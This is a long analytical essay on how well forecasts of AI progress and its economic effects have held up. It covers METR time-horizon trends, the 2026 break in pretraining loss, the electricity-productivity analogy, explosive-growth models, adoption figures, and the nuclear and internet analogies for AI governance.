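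The forecasters who were too cautious about AI were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did. Applying a rule such as "forecasters are too cautious about new technology" would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

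Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Even so, the result weakens the case for preferring expert judgment to trend extrapolation, and it agrees with what Meng, Way and colleagues found for energy costs.

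The tournament's short-term results don't help much in choosing between views of the distant future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. A clearer test will come in 2030. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

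AI researchers have also changed their forecasts quickly. Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and 2023, asking when machines would outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may well have caused much of the change.

People should change their forecasts when they learn something important, so a large revision isn't necessarily a mistake. But if researchers can predict that they will choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. This is some evidence that forecasters were adjusting too slowly, though a single burst of surprising progress could also explain all of these shifts.

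The surveys' dates also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023 the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming humans at every task, although the two milestones sound much alike. The automation date was also 48 years earlier than it had been in 2022. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the revision of the every-task date from 2060 to 2047.

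### Trends that sped up

Forecasters who extrapolate trends need a measure of AI ability that stays comparable over the years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long software tasks take skilled people and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours has a time horizon of two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines the results of many tests into a single score.

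The time horizon and Epoch AI's index both rose steadily for a while and then began to rise faster. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, so its doubling time fell from more than seven months to about three and a half. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's own estimate for the time horizon was a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

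A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that a line with a bend in it will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore ran hindcasts, as others had done for cost trends, and compared eight curves, including a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, gave the best predictions on three of the four measures tested. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine the exact rate of growth.

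The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. In the fourth measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that the shared acceleration could come from how people build these tests, in which case the two measures don't confirm each other.

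The time horizon is also hard to measure. Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's graph therefore don't always represent equal progress.

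The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This helps forecasters, because an error in the growth rate soon matters more than an error in the starting point. Over two years, threefold annual growth multiplies the time horizon by 9, while tenfold growth multiplies it by 100.

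On 14 January, Cotra, who later joined METR, made a set of predictions about 2026. A month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

### The breaks of 2026

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss for 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training.

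Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a break in February 2026. These yearly declines raise the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment of text by about 2% and 17%, respectively.

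This doesn't yet meet the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for a discontinuity. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months. The same drop would have taken a little over five years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was four to five years ahead of its earlier trend. If the new rate continues, the gap will pass ten years before the end of 2027.

However, the old trend may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from training after pretraining, which this measure doesn't capture. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns that a change in how the models divide up text may have affected the numbers, and that the test sample was small.

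gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly dull explanation for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If so, the company was catching up, and the best guide to the future may be the average over the whole period. That works out at about 0.045 a year, which is twice the old rate instead of seven times. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, not as a certainty.

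According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that the loss had broken from its trend while two capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar METR index, had not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long answers, which a test of predicting one fragment at a time can't measure. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems. A sevenfold change in the loss trend is therefore not evidence that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

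Anthropic's own models did start improving faster on benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought much of this was probably due to AI helping Anthropic's researchers, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

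A late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers another explanation. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If the same new kind of training sped up each company once, adding the two speedups together would make the acceleration look much larger than it was. This explanation is simpler, and it doesn't require coding assistants to have transformed research in 2025. But the data for a single company are sparse, and both causes could have contributed.

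### What to conclude from a faster trend

A forecaster who sees a break in a trend can keep the old rate, adopt the new one, or assume that progress will keep accelerating. The right choice depends on the cause of the break. If a company has cleared a backlog, its progress should slow again. A better training method could produce a new steady rate, as the two straight lines in Epoch AI's test suggest. If AI systems are speeding up the research that improves them, even the new rate may soon be too low.

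Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 20 hours (an invented figure). After a year, it would be 60 hours at the pre-2024 growth rate and 200 hours at the later rate. After three years, it would be 540 hours or 20,000 hours, which is about three months or ten years of full-time work. Over one year, a forecaster can reasonably favour the newer rate, because next year's systems will mostly come from methods that developers already use. Over three years, the two forecasts differ so much that a single figure would be misleading, and the forecaster should give a range that includes both.

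Keeping the old rate is the hardest choice to defend. Grace found that sharp breaks in technological trends usually came with lasting changes in the rate of progress, and the faster AI trends of 2024 have already lasted about two years. But *METR time horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% can't repeat the fiftyfold increase without a much larger budget. The indexes that METR compared with the loss data had not broken from their trends by December 2026, so the slowdown was not yet visible.

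It may be hard to tell when the pace of AI progress changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading tests within two years of the tests' release. Solar forecasters could use the same measure, price per watt, for decades, but AI forecasters have to keep adding harder tests and estimating how the new scores compare with the old ones. An error in that estimate could be mistaken for a change in the speed of progress.

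## Do earlier technologies show how fast AI will change the economy?

Even a perfect measure of AI's abilities would not show how soon AI will change what people produce and earn. Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions about this from older technologies. Some expect slow change and cite electricity, which took about forty years to raise factory productivity much. Others expect fast change because the world economy grew far faster after the arrival of farming, and again after that of industry.

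### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for years, yet American productivity was growing slowly. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that electricity had gone through the same phase.

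Thomas Edison opened an electric power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites from David's article.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. When factory owners first bought electric motors, most used them to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some fuel but left the building and the order of work unchanged. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. In *From Shafts to Wires*, a study of this change between 1880 and 1930, Devine (1983) found that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

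David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain where that extra output came from. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners would scrap a working factory to get these benefits, and electricity from power companies was expensive until its real price fell during the First World War. In the 1920s companies built many new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

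The table shows the yearly growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) in manufacturing.

| Country | Before | Surge | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | |

Growth sped up in 13 of 14 American industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one possible cause, but the labour market had also changed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour well. David and Wright think the surge required both electricity and the change in the labour market.

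The forty-year delay also comes from the United States, the first country to electrify its factories. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories had electrified more completely than America's by 1930. Both countries could copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error.

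David inferred that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed in them. This judgement held up well, since American labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year in the early 1990s to about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998. Growth stayed high until around 2004, then fell to roughly its old rate. Krugman expected in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, and David's analogy would have given him a better forecast.

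No one could have predicted from the analogy how large the computer boom would be or that it would last only about a decade. David and Wright write that the history of electricity gives a reason for patience but doesn't show that a surge must follow or how fast computers will spread. A technology that never raises productivity also shows no gains in its early years, so a lack of early gains can't distinguish a late success from a failure.

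One reason personal computers paid off slowly is that many offices used them as terminals for the old mainframe, much as factories had used the first electric motors to turn the old drive shafts. People produced better-looking documents, but their employers organised the work as before.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied David's history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They divide the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. This table draws on their essay and on slides by Narayanan.

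| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with them | Trials with professionals | Products that usually work are not reliable enough |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
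| Diffusion | Use spreads and organisations adapt | Economic statistics | Safety, company structure, laws and customs |

Their argument has five main premises.

**Organisations are slow to use AI where mistakes can do serious harm.** Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that tried a newer tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the tool look accurate in tests on old records but didn't help it spot new cases early.

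**People change their habits slowly even where mistakes do little harm.** In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor rely here on David's account of how factories adopted electricity.

**AI must learn some things from the real world.** AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but their work took two decades because they couldn't let the cars learn through repeated crashes. Much of what companies know also isn't written down, so each company may have to teach its AI systems separately.

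**Benchmarks overstate how useful AI is.** GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single correct answer.

Once a machine can do a task cheaply, that work loses value and people move on to tasks the machine can't do. People would therefore still have jobs even if machines did everything that people do today.

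Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will take decades to unfold, however fast researchers improve the methods. Their premise about serious mistakes has good support, though much of it comes from hospitals and public agencies, which adopt technology more slowly than most businesses. The comparison with factories is weaker, because a factory owner who wanted a separate motor for each machine had to pay for a new building, whereas an office can start using an AI system the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that using software well takes far longer than installing it, and the history of the personal computer supports them. But an AI system may be able to help a company reorganise its work, which an electric motor could not do. If AI can do that well, the delay could be much shorter than electricity's.

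In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between AI's capabilities and its effects on society, which they said many readers found almost tautological. The claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply any particular speed. Their testable forecast is that these effects will take decades. The guide also illustrates the difference between forecasting a technology and forecasting its consequences. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the next five years of AI. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he conceded that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

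In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI changes the economy more than AI's abilities will. But they now stress that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a sudden breakthrough. The new essay treats AI that automates AI research as a possibility worth testing for regularly. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

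Kapoor and colleagues also want to reduce the obstacles. If AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, for example, they want to know how regulators could speed up the trials. This makes their forecast partly self-defeating, like some of the warnings about nuclear weapons, because the more obstacles reformers remove, the less accurate the prediction of slow change will be.

### Growth that has sped up before

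The case for fast change starts from a much longer history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) modelled two million years of world output as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson's preferred version had three periods.

| Period | Time for the economy to double | Speed relative to the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
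| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson then asked what would happen if there were another transition like these. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, the next doubling time would be 329/246 = 1.3 weeks or 329/144 = 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The model's forecast is precise because it rests on almost no data. A second version, which adds four growth curves together, fitted the past nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the preferred version. It gave a next doubling time of about 2.6 weeks to 4 years and possible starting dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, while the preferred version gave 1976 or 1996. With so few past transitions, a small change in the formula can move the forecast by more than a century.

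The preferred version has also overestimated growth. It implied that the economy was still part-way from farming to industrial growth and would reach the midpoint in 2020. The growth rate at the midpoint is the average of the two periods' rates, or about 5.5% a year. The world economy has been growing at closer to 3%.

Errors in the ancient data add to the problem. If an estimate of world output in the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, the implied growth rate over the next thousand years is off by about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is nearly the whole growth rate of Hanson's farming period. In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, someone who had fitted an elaborate model to this record conceded that the data may be too poor for such mathematics to add much to a verbal argument.

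Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relied less on the shape of the growth curve than on the reasons growth sped up. Davidson asked whether explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. At that rate the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at today's 3%.

History supports two conflicting extrapolations of economic growth. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests it will continue at that rate. But world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a third might take only decades. One curve that fits the long record reaches infinite output in 2047, so it can't be taken literally.

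Davidson's explanation is a feedback loop. For most of history, better ideas such as new crops produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Growth has stayed roughly constant since then, as the theory predicts. AI could restore the loop if it could do nearly all the work that people do, including research, because a richer economy could then build more AI workers.

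An invented example shows why growth would then accelerate. Suppose an AI worker costs $100,000 to build and produces $50,000 worth of goods a year, of which the owners spend a fifth on more AI workers. Then

growth of the AI workforce = (0.2 × 50,000) / 100,000 = 10% a year.

If research by those AI workers doubles what each one produces and halves the cost of building one, the rate becomes (0.2 × 100,000) / 50,000 = 40% a year. Human workers don't multiply like this when the economy gets richer, so the same research would raise output without increasing the number of researchers.

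This explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900, which a fitted curve does not. But it rests on very few events, and economists can explain in other ways why industry took off when it did. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because new ideas are getting harder to find.

In a survey that Davidson cites, every economist thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year through 2100. But the survey showed them data only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI, so they were forecasting from a century of steady growth.

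### Where the two sides disagree

Davidson's conclusion depends on AI being able to replace almost all human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen soon, and think the tasks still left to humans will slow everything else down. How fast AI changes the economy therefore depends a good deal on how much a few unautomated tasks can limit growth.

Tasks that AI can't speed up can slow growth a lot. If a drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials, it will still take seven years even if AI reduces the laboratory work to nothing. If AI did 90% of all work instantly and people needed as long as ever for the other 10%, output could rise at most tenfold. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 12% growth a year, which is four times today's rate but far below 30%. Explosive growth requires the slow tasks to keep shrinking, and we can't learn whether they will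 from the history of electricity or farming.

The AI researchers who expect labour to be fully automated decades after machines can outperform people at every task may also expect a long delay between ability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring both, though the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two forecasts.

### Four years after ChatGPT

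OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of data on generative AI use. Comparisons with earlier technologies depend on the starting date and on what counts as use.

| Technology and starting date | What someone measured | Years after start | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1882 | American homes with electric light | About 18 | 3% |
| Electricity, 1882 | American factory power from electricity | 37 | Just over 50% |
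| Personal computer, 1981 | American adults using one | 3 | 20% |
| Internet, 1995 | American adults using it | 2 | 20% |
| Generative AI, 2022 | American adults using it | 2 | 40% |
| Generative AI, 2022 | American employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 4 | 53% |
| Generative AI, 2022 | American employees using AI at work daily | 4 | 16% |
| Generative AI, 2022 | American businesses using AI | 4 | 25% |

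The employee figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the business figure comes from Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). AI has reached people faster than computers or the internet did, partly because they already owned the devices they needed. But a family that paid a few thousand dollars for a computer in 1984 probably used it more than someone who asks AI an occasional question uses AI. For this reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argued that AI adoption, measured by hours of use, could be slower than that of the personal computer. The definition of adoption matters a lot, since Gallup found that more than three times as many employees use AI occasionally as use it every day.

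AI could be widely used and still change the economy slowly. By 1919 American factories got half their power from electricity, but their productivity had hardly grown in the previous ten years. A better test is whether companies benefit from using AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Companies may be adopting AI without reorganizing their work around it, just as the factories in David's account bought electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. The result would fit equally well if AI's benefits were modest.

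Sales by AI companies have grown much faster than the share of businesses using AI, which is rising only gradually. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times its level a year earlier. Many customers pay according to how much they use, so these figures suggest that existing users are using AI far more intensively, which surveys that only count users don't measure.

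Together the two companies earn about $108 billion a year at that rate, or roughly 0.1% of the world economy. Hanson would expect to see a small sector growing this fast before a new period of growth. But he also observed that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. If the two companies' revenue grew twelvefold every year, it would exceed the world's output in under three years. Some slowing is already visible. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November.

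Evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure. Companies can stop recruiting juniors more easily than they can reorganise, so an early effect would probably appear among young people. A weak economy can also hurt young workers, though American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026.

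So far the whole economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and anyone who predicted explosive growth by 2026 was wrong. Davidson's forecast ran to 2100 and concerned AI that can replace nearly all human labour, which does not exist yet, so four years of ordinary growth are weak evidence against it. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with a close parallel to electricity, and forecasters should allow for gains arriving well before the 2060s, when a forty-year delay would end.

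### What investment booms can predict

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Many people compare this spending with the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, and technology shares collapsed in 2000, but people kept using the railways and the internet.

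The railway and fibre booms are a reasonable guide to the risk for investors, who can lose money on a useful technology by paying too much for it or building too early, as the owners of unused fibre did. They are little help in predicting whether AI will raise productivity. Both booms are famous because the technology succeeded, so they can't show how often a boom produces nothing useful. A crash in AI might also leave less behind for later users, because the chips in a data centre become outdated within years, whereas a railway cutting lasts for generations.

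## Is AI like nuclear weapons, the internet or genetic engineering?

People also use earlier technologies to predict how dangerous AI will be and whether anyone can control it. Many compare AI to nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Others compare AI to the internet, which grew with little government control, or to genetic engineering, whose scientists paused some of their own experiments in 1974.

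*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines how governments and scientists controlled nuclear weapons, the internet, genetic engineering and encryption. Vermeer concludes that the best precedent depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style control might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave it mostly to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is the better guide. This advice is sensible, but following it requires forecasting what AI will be like before choosing a precedent.

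| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Internet | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Publicly funded researchers, then companies | Universities and companies | Mostly companies |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | Few, apart from skill | Advanced chips, for the best models |
| Ease of copying | Hard, since every bomb needs its own material | Easy for software, slow for cables | Organisms copy themselves | Easy for anyone who has the trained model |
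| Range of uses | Narrow | Very wide | Wide, within medicine, farming and industry | Most mental work |
| Visibility of harm | Obvious | Gradual and disputed | Possibly delayed and hard to trace | Ranges from obvious to hidden |
| Can it act by itself? | No | No, though some programs spread across it | It can reproduce but not plan | Increasingly, on long tasks |

### The case for nuclear-style control

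In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues for learning from nuclear weapons. Nearly every other invention of the 1940s, from the jet engine to the microwave oven, spread around the world, but only nine countries have the bomb.

Robichaud draws three lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The first is that weak rules can become stronger. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had no effective way of catching cheats, but governments tightened controls after India's nuclear test in 1974 and again after inspectors found a secret Iraqi programme in 1991. The second is that regulators should look for a choke point, which is enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs and probably computing power for AI. The third is that norms matter, because many governments that could have built a bomb chose not to.

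Comparing AI to nuclear weapons supports a forecast that governments could keep most of the world from building the most dangerous AI, since both depend on a scarce input and could do enormous harm. But these features explain only part of nuclear restraint. The strongest cause was that most countries able to build a bomb saw little use for one. That cause is weak or missing for AI, because almost every government will see uses for it in hospitals, banks and armies.

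Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. One Taiwanese company dominates the production of advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its quality. They would rather build on bodies such as those that set international standards for aviation and telecoms.

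Chips are very hard to make, so the comparison with uranium shouldn't be dismissed too quickly, but controls on chips weaken faster than controls on uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If better training methods cut that computation by a factor of three each year, roughly the recent rate, a developer could match today's best systems after four years with 1/81 of the computation. Chip controls could therefore delay the spread of a given ability, but probably not prevent it. They should work best against the newest systems, which need the most chips.

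*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the limits of treating chips like uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy. Hatz still defends the comparison, because people can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI is much like a bomb. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

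Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, which Hatz also reviews, supports another fairly specific forecast. Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite its extreme security, so Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak too, leaving the leading developer little time to work on safety before rivals catch up. This is one of the better uses of the nuclear analogy, because the secrets leaked when many people knew them and a rival badly wanted them, and both conditions hold for AI. A thief who copies a trained model also gets a working product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium.

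### Who pays for the race

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts the habit of explaining the present through famous historical episodes. He argues that when people feel uncertain, they turn to history and choose stories with tacitly reassuring endings, such as the defeat of fascism or governments' management of the nuclear arms race. They talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks this leads them to underestimate the danger and, above all, how new the situation is.

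Some people use the same history to raise alarm. When the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original was a warning, not a blueprint. The scientists who compared AI with nuclear war also meant the comparison as a warning. But a stronger version of Tooze's argument is that no precedent can end with everyone dead, because every past disaster left survivors to write about it. A record of survival, such as the years since 1945 without nuclear war, is weak evidence that the danger was small.

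Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI mainly because the two differ in who pays for the work and who profits. The American government paid for the bomb. According to Caixin's Chinese edition of his column (2026), AI came out of the private sector and the search and advertising businesses. Tooze says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now fuel it.

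AI investment is also projected to take up about fifteen times as large a share of American output as the Manhattan Project did. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes an estimate that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1% of American output from 1942 to 1945.

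A colleague of Tooze's remarked that President Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb without causing a stock market crash. Cancelling the AI boom might well cause one, which supports the forecast that AI will be harder for governments to stop than the bomb would have been. The difference also means that AI development could slow if investors lost confidence, without anyone deciding that it should.

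In an earlier essay, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, historians and philosophers of science Martin and Halina reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons. They point out that physicists had done most of the basic science before the project began in 1942. The remaining problem was hard but well defined, and everyone knew the project had succeeded when the first test bomb exploded. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. These are good reasons not to expect an AI project to meet a deadline just because the Manhattan Project took three years.

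Martin and Halina also distinguished AI from the atomic bomb because the bomb had an unmatched budget and was built amid fear of a Nazi bomb. AI companies have since far outspent the Manhattan Project, and many people now think AI threatens human survival. Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later. That fits the way companies have built AI, but the grid can't make plans, so its history is a poor guide to the danger of losing control of AI.

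### Open networks and leaked code

The internet resembles AI in that companies lead its development and its most valuable products are digital. Some people infer that openness will keep AI safe too. Vermeer considers the early internet perhaps the best case of private-led governance. The American government paid for the research, bought some of the first networks and then let engineers set the standards in public.

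Openness worked for the early internet partly because the network posed no obvious threat to anyone's life. AI is also digital and privately built, but those features aren't what made the internet safe. A forecaster who expects open AI development to go equally well has to assume that AI is about as harmless, which is the point in dispute.

Another part of internet history applies better to AI. Vermeer mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet see its effects. By the time they can, the technology is hard to change. For example, a different design for the system that translates website names into network addresses might have made censorship harder. Technologies become hard to change because people build on early designs, and people are already building on AI.

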